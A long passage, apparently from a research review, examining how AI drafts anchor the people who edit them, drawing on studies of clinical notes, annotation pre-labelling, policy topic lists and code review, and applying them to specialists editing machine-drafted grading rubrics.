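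Edited drafts scored higher than documents written from scratch in every row of the table, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that starting from a draft generally makes specialists' work worse. The advantage is less certain than the table suggests. In the main analysis by Takayama and colleagues, it was statistically significant for referral letters but not for summaries, and only one rater scored each case. Raters in the Seoul study saw each draft six times, once for every physician, and may have come to recognise it. When Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each case, the edited notes were still significantly more clinically useful than the manual ones, but not significantly more complete or correct.

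Editing had different effects in the two studies. In Seoul, physicians made good drafts more concise but slightly less complete and less correct, while in the Japanese trial they raised the scores of weaker drafts by about two points or more. A strong draft has fewer faults to fix and more sound material that editing can damage. The Seoul drafts may have needed less fixing because they came from a model that the developers had trained on the same hospital's discharge notes.

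In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians oversaw consultations by g-AMIE, an AI system that drafts clinical notes and messages to patients. They edited the plan section in half of the scenarios, but an independent panel that compared edited and unedited notes found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care, including the diagnoses and management plans.

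Song and colleagues also repeated Chen and colleagues' comparison, using automatic measures of text similarity. On a scale from 0 to 1, the edited notes' overlap in wording was 0.83 with the drafts and 0.69 with the same physician's manual notes. Their similarity in meaning was 0.97 with the drafts and 0.93 with the manual notes. Five of the six physicians followed this pattern, while the sixth's edited notes were about as close to their own manual notes as to the drafts. Drafts therefore still influenced physicians' edits with a model later than GPT-4, but here they moved most physicians towards notes that raters preferred to the physicians' own.

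### What surgeons changed and what they let stand

Interviews with surgeons help explain how a better-rated answer can still contain advice that its editor would not have given. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, a second edited an AI draft directly, and a third revised an AI draft by instructing the model. Doctors who had not answered the question then rated the answers blind.

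They rated both kinds of edited answer as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch. But the from-scratch answers were easy to improve on, averaging only 90 characters against 335 for the directly edited drafts. A surgeon who has a minute to answer a common question may write much less than they know. An expert whose whole task is to write a rubric might leave out less, so a draft would have less to add.

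Doctors changed only 34 of the 144 drafts that they could edit directly, but they caught plain mistakes in their own field. A surgeon corrected a draft stating that surgeons do not put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery. Another draft advised fasting for six hours beforehand, which suits a general anaesthetic but not the local one that these patients usually receive. Every participant performed at least ten cataract operations a week, so these errors contradicted their routine practice.

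One surgeon said that he edited drafts only where he strongly disagreed. He left in advice that patients could take a "head bath" after one week, though he would have told them two, because the draft was "not completely wrong". Classic anchoring predicts a partial adjustment, such as a change to ten days, but he left the figure as it was. A specialist with the same habit would correct a weight of 1 that should be 10 but leave a 6 that they would have set at 8, so the draft's moderate errors would remain in the final weights.

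The doctors' edits also leaned towards cutting, partly because the drafts were long and patients want short answers. In the direct-editing group, Sharma and colleagues counted 39 deletions and 27 substitutions but found new content in only 14 answers. The doctors also described a change in what they were looking for. One recalled that when writing from scratch, "I always thought 'Am I forgetting something?'" With a draft, doctors worried about finding their way through the text and deciding what to delete. Working from a draft makes it easy to check only whether the items present are right, without asking what is missing.

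The interface also contributed. A surgeon who edited drafts directly complained that it was hard to find a place for a new sentence and match the draft's style. He found it much easier to tell the model what to add and let it fit the text together. This obstacle should matter less for rubrics, because criteria are separate lines and an editor can add one at the end without disturbing the others.

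### Omissions and invented details in clinical notes

The difference between the reviewer's two kinds of error matters because the faults in AI-written notes can be mostly omissions. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) tested two ambient scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the clinical note. Medical residents acted out 11 scripted consultations and then searched the resulting notes for errors. They found 127 errors in 44 notes: 88 omissions, 10 inappropriate additions, 10 wrong statements and 19 instances of irrelevant or misplaced text.

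These are only the errors the residents noticed, so the true number of omissions could be higher. Biro and colleagues suspect that omissions are the hardest errors to find in a note, as they are in a rubric, and *For the record*, a review of such tools, reaches the same conclusion from simulation studies. It also cites evidence that human review can work well, cutting clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) reports that, in routine care, the drafts clinicians used had fewer errors overall than the ones they discarded but slightly more often missed a need to escalate care.

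Song and colleagues checked their 50 drafts for both kinds of fault. They found one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. That detection rate is much higher than the one in three among the primary care physicians, but it is based on a single error that directly contradicted the treatment record.

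The audit also found six drafts with omissions. When physicians wrote notes for these cases by hand, 21 of the 36 notes left out the same item, and Song and colleagues conclude that the missing items were minor. But the other 15 notes included the item. To learn whether the drafts caused omissions, one would need to know how often the same physicians restored the item when they edited the draft for the same case. The researchers traced the invented splint into the edited notes but not the omissions, so the audit gives a detection rate for only one kind of fault.

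### Students who wrote their own notes first

An AI note had little effect on medical students at Yale, perhaps because they had already written their own. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (2026), all 104 first-year students examined an actor playing a patient and wrote a clinical note without the scribe's output. Forty-seven of them then received an AI note made from a recording of the same encounter and had 48 hours to combine the two notes. Raters scored ten elements of each note, such as the medical history, the physical findings and the plan of care, without knowing which notes were which.

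Scores for nine of the ten elements hardly changed, but the average score for the chief complaint, the short statement of why the patient came, fell from 69.1 to 59.6 out of 100. Fully acceptable statements fell from 21 to 16, and unacceptable ones rose from three to seven. Full marks required the duration of the symptoms, but only eight of the 47 AI notes included it in that section. If students shortened their own statements to match, they deleted a correct detail because the AI note lacked it, which is worse than failing to fill a gap in the draft.

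An investigator came up with that explanation after the scores were in, by looking at the AI notes for what might account for the drop, and did not trace which students had removed a duration. The result is also borderline (P = .05), and the researchers made ten comparisons without correcting for their number. If seeing the AI note had no effect, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one result at that level about 40% of the time.

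Little changed elsewhere, and this is easier to explain. The researchers suggest that cognitive forcing, which made the students commit to a judgement before they saw the machine's, protected them from anchoring. Of the 47 students, 26 said that the AI note left out important details, so the group was not simply overlooking its faults. Their own notes were also good to begin with, so there was little room for improvement.

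Writing first cannot be the whole explanation, because the oncologists in Boston and the emergency physicians in Seoul also answered the same cases unaided before editing the drafts, and their edited versions still resembled the machine's. The Yale students started from their own notes, deciding what to change after reviewing both versions, whereas the physicians started from the AI draft. The students also had two days for the task, while the emergency physicians spent a median of 32 seconds on each edited note. Specialists might therefore need to write their own criteria before opening the AI draft, and then edit their own list rather than the draft. The Yale study had no group that saw the AI note first, so this remains a hypothesis.

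### Reviewing a rubric without a patient's record

Clinicians who edit notes can check the draft against other sources. In the trial by Takayama and colleagues, the physicians had the full patient record and could copy from it, so they could catch errors such as the wrong eye or a missing operation. Any physician could likewise reread the message for the child's symptoms, but most of the primary care physicians still missed the ketoacidosis.

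A rubric editor often has only the question and perhaps a reference answer. Comparing the draft with the reference can reveal a criterion that contradicts it or a point in the answer that no criterion covers, but not a requirement missing from both. If the drafting model worked from that same reference, as in *Xpertbench*, the draft probably covers most of what the reference contains, and the remaining gaps are likely to be ones this comparison won't reveal. The editor has to rely on their own knowledge to find them, like a clinician reviewing a note with no record or recollection of the visit.

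Rubric editors may find a third or more of the defects. They may have more time than a physician clearing an inbox, review may be their main task, and a single criterion is easier to examine than a claim inside a paragraph. The message study also included only four errors, and the rate could be quite different for other errors or other specialists.

The higher ratings for edited documents are also an imperfect guide to edited rubrics. Extra explanation in a message may help the patient and adds little beyond reading time, but every extra criterion in a rubric reduces the others' share of the points. Suppose a 20-point rubric gives 8 points, or 40% of the total, for telling a patient to come in today. If the editor leaves in another 12 points of harmless patient education that the model proposed, that share falls to 25%. A drafting model that favored education over direct instructions, as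 GPT-4 did in the Boston study, would tend to shift points this way even if every criterion it wrote were true.

Agreement between reviewers is an unreliable substitute for a missing record when they have all edited the same draft. The Boston oncologists agreed far more after they had all edited GPT-4's drafts, but much of what they agreed on came from the drafts. Agreement between two specialists is stronger evidence if at least one of them listed the requirements before seeing the draft.

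## Experiments in which annotators correct machine-suggested labels

Developers train and test many AI systems on texts, images or recordings that people have sorted into categories. In pre-labelling, also called pre-annotation, a model proposes a label for each item, and a person confirms, changes or removes the label. A specialist editing a draft rubric does much the same with each criterion, but has no fixed set of options to choose from.

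Labels are quick to produce and easy to count, so these experiments can be much larger than those with clinicians. One by Beck and colleagues had 2,784 participants. Many of the experiments also include a group that labels without machine suggestions.

### Crowdworkers labelling community discussions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment that recruited 350 crowdworkers to label excerpts from recorded discussions. (The number in a preprint is 410, but 350 fits the design of seven groups of 50.) Most groups worked on 200 excerpts from New York discussions about COVID-19 and vaccination. They chose from 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" for a speaker whose relatives influenced a health decision, and could give an excerpt several labels or none.

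One group worked unaided. Three groups saw GPT-4's suggestions, one as a line of text under the excerpt, one as the same line with a note that it came from AI, and one as labels already highlighted on the form. A fifth group saw text suggestions from Llama 3.1. The last two groups repeated the unaided and plain-text versions with discussions from Boston and a different set of labels.

Five people in each group labelled every excerpt. For the New York excerpts, the table gives the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that the annotators also chose, depending on how many of the five had to agree.

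| Annotators who had to choose the label | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

These figures probably exaggerate how much each person changed, because a majority vote magnifies small shifts. If each of five people independently has a 45% chance of choosing a label, at least three will choose it 41% of the time. If each person's chance rises to 70%, the majority figure rises to 84%. A change of about 25 percentage points per person could therefore produce the result in the first row of the table. The per-person change is a better guide for rubric projects, which often rely on one or two specialists per rubric.

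Annotators found the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they were told that the suggestions came from AI. How the suggestions were presented had some effect, since unanimous agreement with GPT-4 was most common when the labels were already highlighted. A draft rubric is most like this pre-highlighted version, because its criteria stay in the list unless the specialist removes them.

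Annotators took longer with suggestions, although Schroeder and colleagues had expected the suggestions to save time. Unaided annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on each New York excerpt, compared with 66 to 79 seconds for those given GPT-4's suggestions and 91 seconds for those given Llama's. The assisted groups were also asked to rate the suggestions, which may account for some of the extra time.

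Annotators with suggestions were more confident in their answers and felt they understood the task better, but they did no better on questions that checked their understanding. Each person got only two such questions, and nearly everyone in an earlier trial had agreed on the answers, so the check could detect only serious confusion. Still, the result gives no reason to treat a reviewer's confidence as a sign of quality.

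The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude from the labeled excerpts. Unaided annotators found four excerpts in which a speaker had based a vaccination decision on data, while those who saw GPT-4's text suggestions found 19. A health department using the second set of labels might put far more effort into publishing statistics.

Schroeder and colleagues' experiment is strong evidence that suggestions change people's labels, but it leaves open whether the new labels were worse. Unaided crowdworkers agreed with one another only weakly or moderately, and GPT-4 may have been right about some labels that they missed. Community workers had earlier labelled quotes from the New York discussions using the same codebook, and their labels might have helped to judge the changes, but the researchers instead used the unaided crowd's majority as their standard.

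### Agreement between people who start from the same labels

In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had the same annotators label social media comments about the housing market unaided in the first round and correct a language model's labels in the second. The labels covered how concerned the writer was, what affected affordability, and what the writer thought made the situation better or worse.

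Agreement was much higher in the second round, and the annotators used the labels in significantly different proportions and combinations. The model's own labels did not shift similarly, which makes it less likely that the comments had changed. Because the unaided round came first, practice could explain some of the extra agreement, but it less obviously explains the change in label use. Francis and colleagues conclude that the model's labels eroded the annotators' individual perspectives.

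Agreement among annotators, which developers often treat as evidence that labels are reliable, is weaker evidence when the annotators all edit the same drafts, as the Boston oncologists did.

Annotators who see the same machine suggestions can agree more often without becoming more accurate. Suppose two annotators each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. If both instead keep a model's answer on the same half of the questions, they agree on all of that half and on 68% of the rest, or 84% overall. If the model is right 80% of the time on that half, the annotators' accuracy stays at 80%. If it is right only 60% of the time, their accuracy falls to 70%, but their agreement is still 84%.

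Annotators for the Penn Treebank, one of the best-known collections of labelled text, marked each word's part of speech. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) cites a 1993 experiment by Marcus and colleagues in which annotators agreed on 92.8% of words when they worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. Some of that gain may have come from the program preventing slips, and some from annotators approving the same questionable tags. The agreement figures alone cannot separate the two.

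Extra agreement can be harmless when it concerns unimportant details, such as the exact second a fight starts in a video. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025) asked 18 people to mark events in ambiguous video clips and judge whether they were normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five videos from scratch and five with a model's suggestions. The suggestions cut the average time by 23% and made the annotators more consistent, but the variety of meanings they gave to events changed only slightly. They seem to have used the suggestions mainly to decide where an event began and ended. Gutiérrez and colleagues call the study a pilot and don't rule out subtler anchoring on meaning.

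Rubric projects could make a similar distinction. A shared draft that leads two physicians to word a criterion the same way has probably done no harm. It is more worrying if the draft leads both to omit an emergency warning that each would have written unaided.

### Scoring a model against labels edited from its own output

Developers often measure a model's accuracy by comparing its labels with people's. If those people started from the model's labels, any error they miss counts as a correct answer.

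In this invented example, a model labels 100 comments, and annotators working unaided give 70 of them the same label. An expert panel finds that all 70 shared labels are correct. Of the 30 disputed comments, the annotators labelled 20 correctly and the model labelled the other 10 correctly. A second group, which would have made the same judgements as the first if unaided, starts from the model's labels and changes only 12 of the disputed ones. The model's labels were correct for a third of the 12 changed comments and a third of the 18 left unchanged.

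| Labels | Correct according to the panel | Same as the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own | 80 | 100 |
| Written unaided | 90 | 70 |
| Edited from the model's | 84 | 88 |

The model's real accuracy is 80%. It scores 70% against the unaided labels, which is too low because the annotators made mistakes of their own. Against the edited labels it scores 88%, although the model has not changed and the edited labels are less accurate than the unaided ones. In general:

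measured accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*

*a* is the model's agreement with unaided labels, and *k* is the share of disagreements that editors leave in place. In the example, 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.88. A high *k* is not always a fault. If the editors had kept the 10 disputed model labels that were right and changed the other 20, every edited label would have been correct and the model would have scored its true accuracy of 80%.

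Schroeder and colleagues found that models' labels matched people's labels much more closely when those people had seen the model's suggestions. They measured the match with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a model gives wrong labels and when it misses right ones. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 and Llama 0.44 against unaided labels, and each averaged 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Scores tended to rise most on labels where the model and unaided people had disagreed most. GPT-4's score for excerpts about trust in community organisations rose from 0.28 to 0.82, while its score for discussion of life after the pandemic stayed at 0.81.

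Berzak and colleagues found the same effect in trained annotators. Five students, most of them linguistics majors, had trained for two months and then spent five months marking the grammar of English sentences. For each of 360 new sentences, one student marked the grammar from scratch and a second reviewed the result. Two others each corrected the output of a different parser, a program that analyses grammar. The table shows the percentage of words for which each parser's grammatical link and link type both matched each set of labels.

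| Labels used as the answer key | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch, then reviewed | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Edited from Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Edited from RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers were almost equally accurate when scored against labels made from scratch, but each scored several points higher than the other against labels edited from its own output. Each also scored higher against labels edited from the other's output than against the from-scratch labels, probably because the two parsers made some of the same choices. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the labels, so trust in machines is an unlikely explanation. Careless skipping is also unlikely, because they had to mark their approval of each word. This makes the result some of the better evidence for anchoring as distinct from automation bias.

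Missing criteria pose the greatest risk for rubrics, because the fewer of them a specialist notices, the better the drafting model appears to perform. Suppose 20 points matter for a task and the draft includes 14, so its true coverage is 70%. If a specialist adds two more and the developer checks the draft against the edited rubric, the draft appears to cover 14 of 16 points, or 88%. If the specialist had added nothing, the draft would have appeared to cover 100%.

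A rubric drafted by one model could also favour that model's answers over those of other models, much as the edited labels favoured the parser that had supplied them. Using a second company's model to draft the rubric might not remove this bias, because different models can produce similar judgements that differ from people's. On the New York excerpts, GPT-4 and Llama matched each other more closely (0.62) than either matched the unaided annotators.

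### Studies that found little or no bias

Pre-labelling became standard practice partly because early results were good. In the Penn Treebank experiment, annotators who corrected a program's output were faster than those who worked from scratch, and their labels were more accurate and consistent.

Rehbein and colleagues (2009) studied a harder task, identifying the kind of situation a word describes and who takes part in it. Annotators worked unaided, corrected a program's labels, and corrected accurate labels into which the researchers had inserted errors. Pre-labelling improved quality but did not significantly save time, according to *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (Belcavello, Matos and colleagues, 2025). The annotators made the same kinds of mistakes in all three conditions, so Rehbein and colleagues concluded that the suggestions had not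 corrupted the annotators' judgement.

Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, had four annotators mark the grammar of some Czech texts from scratch and correct a parser's output for others. With no other help, the annotators got 94.5% of words right from scratch and 95.0% when correcting the parser. Pre-labelling also made them faster and more consistent. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* similarly reports that pre-labelling sped up the marking of identifying details in pathology reports and made little difference to quality.

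The difference may be partly because these tasks have firmer answers. Czech annotators have a manual that says how to treat a word that depends on a noun, and whether a string of digits is a patient's phone number is a matter of fact. No manual can fully settle how worried a comment about house prices sounds, and an annotator with no firm view has little reason to reject a plausible suggestion.

The quality of the suggestions also affects the result. The Czech parser by itself labelled roughly 91% of words correctly, so annotators had few errors to miss. Weak models can also be fairly safe, because frequent mistakes discourage complacency. The model used by Belcavello and colleagues was so poor that annotators accepted only 6.6% of its labels unchanged. Recent language models may be riskier on questions of judgement, since their suggestions are nearly always plausible, even when a person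 working alone would have chosen something else.

Training probably helps, but the students in the study by Berzak and colleagues were well trained, worked on grammar and still kept many of the parsers' choices. The study's results differ from the earlier ones partly because the researchers measured different things. The Penn Treebank and Czech studies measured overall accuracy, which can hold steady or rise if suggestions prevent at least as many mistakes as they introduce. Berzak and colleagues also measured how much the suggestions biased annotators towards a particular parser's choices.

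Berzak and colleagues also found that the edited labels were lower in quality. Where the from-scratch and edited labels differed, a student who had worked on neither preferred the from-scratch version in 57% to 64% of cases. However, two people had worked on each from-scratch label and only one on each edited label, so some of the advantage may have come from the second reader. The inferior edited labels were mostly ones that only one parser had proposed. When both parsers had proposed the same label, the judges split almost evenly. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that people review the labels on which several parsers agree and label the rest from scratch.

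Editing a rubric involves both kinds of judgement. Checking a drug dose is like checking a rule of grammar, but setting a point weight is closer to judging the tone of a housing comment. The results of Schroeder and colleagues are therefore a better guide to how machine-drafted weights will affect the specialists who edit them.

### Experts given suggestions

Most of these participants were crowdworkers, students or trained annotators, but *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (Schulz, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) reports on five experts in medicine and four in teaching. They read students' explanations of how they had diagnosed a fictional patient or a pupil's problems, and marked steps in the reasoning, such as proposing a hypothesis or weighing evidence. Three of the medical experts and two of the teaching experts received a model's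 suggestions, and the others received none.

The teaching experts with suggestions agreed with each other slightly more than those without, at 0.77 against 0.73 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Agreement within the two groups had been almost equal before the suggestions began. Agreement between the groups was 0.73, the same as among the unaided experts. It should have been lower if the suggestions had pulled the assisted experts far from their own judgement. In medicine, the suggestions made little difference to agreement. Schulz and colleagues conclude that suggestions made the experts faster and better without introducing "noteworthy biases".

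This result is encouraging for rubric editing, because the experts knew their subjects and the answers weren't obvious. But the groups were very small, and the researchers had told the experts to accept only what they would have marked anyway. The model was also mediocre, with F1 scores of about 0.6, so the experts had less reason to be complacent than specialists who edit a fluent draft from a current language model.

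### Choosing a label and noticing a missing criterion

Schroeder and colleagues' annotators could see all 20 labels on the screen, including those GPT-4 had not suggested. If GPT-4 missed a label, they only had to recognise that it applied, whereas a rubric editor has to think of a missing criterion unprompted. Experiments with a short fixed list of labels are therefore more informative about errors of commission than about errors of omission, and they probably make omissions look easier to repair than they are in a rubric.

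Belcavello and colleagues set a task closer to rubric editing, because annotators had to add material as well as judge suggestions. Five trained annotators labelled Brazilian television news using FrameNet, a catalogue of the situations that words call to mind. For example, "buy" calls to mind a purchase, which requires a buyer and something bought. The version they used has 1,429 situations, too many for anyone to scan. The annotators first labelled sentences from scratch, then corrected a model's labels for different sentences.

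The edited labels included an average of 81 different situations per news story, compared with 68 for labels written from scratch. Most of the increase came from sentences that the from-scratch annotators had left unlabelled. The average number of situations per labelled sentence hardly changed, at 3.7 compared with 3.8. The model's suggestions seem to have drawn annotators' attention to sentences they would otherwise have passed over, and a draft rubric might bring a similar benefit.

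Within each situation, however, the edited labels were less complete. Annotators working from scratch recorded 95.8% of the required participants and details, while those editing the model's output recorded 90.7%. The model had supplied only 34%, largely because it could not record anything a sentence implied but did not state. Those editing its output restored most of what was missing but still recorded less than those working from scratch, as one would expect if a draft's omissions carry over.

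Belcavello and colleagues consider the drop in completeness minor. Completeness fell in five of the 12 news stories, rose in four and stayed the same in three. In three of the five where it fell, annotators had accepted about a fifth of the model's labels unchanged, far more than in any of the other nine stories. That fits the idea that annotators who accept more of a draft repair less of it, but the same few people may have worked on those three stories, and their habits could explain both the high acceptance and the lower completeness.

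Unlike rubric editors, these annotators could also look up what a complete label needed. Once they had settled on a situation such as "purchase", they could find its required participants in FrameNet.

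## Experiments comparing lists made with and without a machine draft

Listing topics, software faults or possible harms is more like rubric editing than choosing from a fixed set of labels is. The closest comparisons come from policy analysis, code review and the testing of AI products. Some suggest that a draft narrows a list, but in others, lists made with AI help were longer or more varied.

### Topic lists from four policy experts

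Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, had four policy experts analyse interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert read the transcript of one interview, about an hour long, and listed its topics. Two worked unaided. The other two received a list of 22 topics that GPT-4 had drawn from all four transcripts, along with the model's topic labels for each paragraph. Each pair then merged its lists, and afterwards all four experts agreed on a single list.

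| | One expert's topics | The other's topics | Topics both named | Different topics in total | Merged list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a draft | 14 | 21 | 8 | 27 | 27 |
| With the model's 22 topics | 14 | 12 | 6 | 20 | 12 |

Most of the aided experts' topics matched the model's. When editing, they mainly grouped or deleted the model's topics and seldom came up with new ones. They questioned its broad labels at first but grew more comfortable with them as they worked.

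The merged lists differ by 15 topics, but the pairs' lists differed by only seven before merging. The other eight arose because the unaided pair kept every topic that either expert had named, while the aided pair reduced its list from 20 topics to 12. The draft may therefore have affected what the experts did with their lists as well as what they noticed. People may be more willing to cut topics that a model supplied than topics they thought of themselves. Some grouping was also necessary because several of the model's topics had overlapping definitions.

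The final list had 20 topics. Eight were the same as the model's, five combined two or more of its topics, and two came from splitting a broader one. The other five did not appear in the model's list in any form: civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia. The unaided pair had considered all five important.

On average, the experts applied each of these topics to only 6.7% of the material in the first four transcripts and 4.7% in four later ones, although civil society advocacy reached 16.4% in the first set. They still insisted on keeping the topic of policing and surveillance, which accounted for only 6%. Rubrics have similar items, such as one that checks for an emergency warning, which may take up one sentence of a long answer but matter more than the rest.

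### How much the list lengths prove

The difference between merged lists of 27 and 12 topics is weak evidence of narrowing, because only two people worked in each arm. One unaided expert listed 14 topics, as many as one of the aided experts. Even if both unaided lists had been longer than both aided ones, that would happen by chance one time in six.

The experts also read different transcripts, and a wide-ranging interview yields more topics than a focused one. The model's list covered all four interviews, while each aided expert had read only one. Aided experts were therefore right to delete topics that never came up in their own transcripts, and the unaided experts had no such topics to delete. This could explain many of the deletions, but not why the aided experts added so little.

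A longer list is not necessarily better. The merged lists shared five topics, so the four experts had 34 different topics to consider, which they reduced to 20. Some of the unaided pair's 27 topics were presumably too narrow or too similar to keep. Grouping topics can also shorten a list without reducing its coverage. In a rubric, merging "states the dose" and "warns about interactions" into one criterion keeps both requirements, but the grader can no longer give credit for only one.

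The final list is also an imperfect standard, because two of the four people who agreed on it had started from the model's topics. The model's list covered 15 of the final 20 topics (75%), but this figure may be too high for the same reason that a model scores well against labels edited from its own output. The experts' behaviour is better evidence than the lengths of their lists. Those with a draft spent their effort rearranging it, while those without one named five topics that the draft lacked and that stayed in the final list.

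### Applying the agreed topics to new interviews

The same experts then applied the 20 agreed topics to four new transcripts, paragraph by paragraph. Each expert labelled one transcript unaided and another by correcting the model's labels. One aided and one unaided expert labelled each transcript, so the two methods can be compared on the same text.

Choi and colleagues measured the model's precision, the share of its labels that the expert also assigned, and its recall, the share of the expert's labels that the model also assigned. Precision was 44.0% and recall 57.7% against the unaided experts, compared with 71.4% and 79.5% against the aided experts. The aided expert agreed with the model more than the unaided expert did on all four transcripts, but Cohen's kappa was higher by only 0.09 on one transcript and by 0.48 on another.

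The researchers report a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴, but their test treats each paragraph as independent evidence, although only four people did the labelling. If suggestions had no effect, agreement would still rise on all four transcripts one time in 16. Schroeder and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger experiment, so the direction of the effect is credible, even though its size in this study is uncertain.

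Aided experts got through 225.0 words a minute, compared with 96.4 for unaided experts, excluding one expert delayed by interruptions. At those speeds, a 9,000-word transcript would take 40 minutes instead of 93. The aided experts may have been faster because the suggestions were good or because they read less carefully. The experiment had no independent answer key that might distinguish between these explanations.

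The draft does not seem to have made the experts use fewer labels. Precision divided by recall gives the number of labels an expert used for each label the model used. If the published figures count all the labels in a transcript, this ratio averaged 0.90 for aided experts and 0.75 for unaided ones, and the aided expert used more labels on three of the four transcripts. The model had not suggested about a fifth of the aided experts' labels.

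The aided experts added few topics in the first stage, probably because they had no agreed list to choose from. Rubric editors might add more if they had a standing list of kinds of criteria to consider, such as emergency warnings and questions the answer should include, but the experiment did not test this.

### Where code reviewers looked

In a larger experiment, reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience to look for problems in short programs. The researchers had planted 48 faults across the programs, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and errors of logic. In one condition, developers reviewed the code from scratch.

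Developers wrote some reviews from scratch, started others from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4), and started the rest from a complete review that listed every planted fault. The researchers had written the complete reviews but told the developers that a machine had produced them. The table compares 24 reviews of each kind on the same programs.

| | From scratch | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
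| Average issues supplied | None | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Average supplied issues kept | None | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Average issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults found | Median 50% | Median 50% | Usually 100% |
| Different lines of code discussed, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

Developers who started with ChatGPT's comments kept most of them and ended up with longer lists than developers who worked from scratch. But their reviews contained about 4.7 issues beyond the comments they kept, compared with 7.7 in reviews written from scratch. Some of that drop is harmless, because developers don't need to find issues that the draft already lists.

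The longer lists did not contain more of the planted faults, which were generally more serious than the other issues. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted faults averaged 2.2, other issues that developers found from scratch averaged 1.8, and other issues that ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6. In one comment, ChatGPT suggested adding explanations to code that was already fairly clear, but it missed a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. The gap between 1.8 and 1.6 is small, and the two raters agreed only modestly.

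ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted faults on average, and developers who started from them found few others. If they had found half of the remaining 58%, matching the success rate of developers working from scratch, they would have reached 71%. Tufano and colleagues conclude that seeing the draft biased the developers. ChatGPT may instead have found the easy faults, leaving harder ones that developers working from scratch would often have missed too. Separating these explanations would require comparing the groups only on the faults that ChatGPT missed.

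The experiment was also too small to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. In the researchers' statistical model, developers with ChatGPT's review had almost the same odds of finding a planted fault as those without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the odds to about double. If developers without the review found 50% of the faults, those with it could find anywhere from about 33% to 67%. The researchers warn that the study may have had too few participants.

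The narrowing showed most clearly in which parts of the code developers discussed. Individual reviews covered a similar number of lines in all three conditions, but as a group, developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews discussed 23% fewer distinct lines than those who worked from scratch. On one program, three developers working from scratch raised eight issues in places that neither of the other two had mentioned, compared with three issues for three developers who had ChatGPT's review.

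Some of this overlap is automatic, because people who start from the same draft keep many of the same comments. The overlap still matters to a rubric project that relies on a second specialist to catch what the first missed.

Developers who received the complete review usually kept every planted fault and still added an average of 5.6 issues of their own. A good enough draft can therefore improve coverage even if people find fewer issues themselves. The complete review did not save time, and the differences in time between the groups were not statistically significant. Developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

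A draft can also help people notice things they would have missed. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues, in which 85 people reviewed code with or without comments from an earlier reviewer. The comments helped people find certain types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked.

### A wider search by individuals

AI suggestions broadened individual searches in an experiment by Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), reported in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*. They asked 71 students to find failures in a shopping chatbot. Most of the students had never done such work. Each spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes with AI help, and about half had the help first. One tool suggested messages to send to the chatbot, another flagged possible failures in its replies, and a third drafted a report.

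With help, the average student tried 3.3 testing strategies instead of 2.5 and covered 3.1 product categories instead of 2.5. The number of failure types rose only from 2.4 to 2.6, a change that was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Without help, the students as a group had covered every strategy and failure type on the researchers' lists. The suggestions mainly led more students to try the less common strategies, and the median number of students who tried a given strategy rose from 10 to 21.5.

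The increase in breadth may be smaller than it appears. The suggestion tool drew on the same list of strategies that Park and colleagues used to measure breadth, so students who followed its suggestions were likely to score well. Students also sent more messages with its help, about 4.4 each compared with 3.5, but the number of strategies per message hardly changed, at 0.76 compared with 0.72.

The suggestions influenced the messages students wrote themselves. Six students described an anchoring effect, including one who said, "I started to write my own prompts that followed a similar style." Another 24 said the tool helped them think of approaches they might not have imagined. The two effects can occur together. One student found the suggestions very helpful when short of ideas but less useful when they already had a clear idea.

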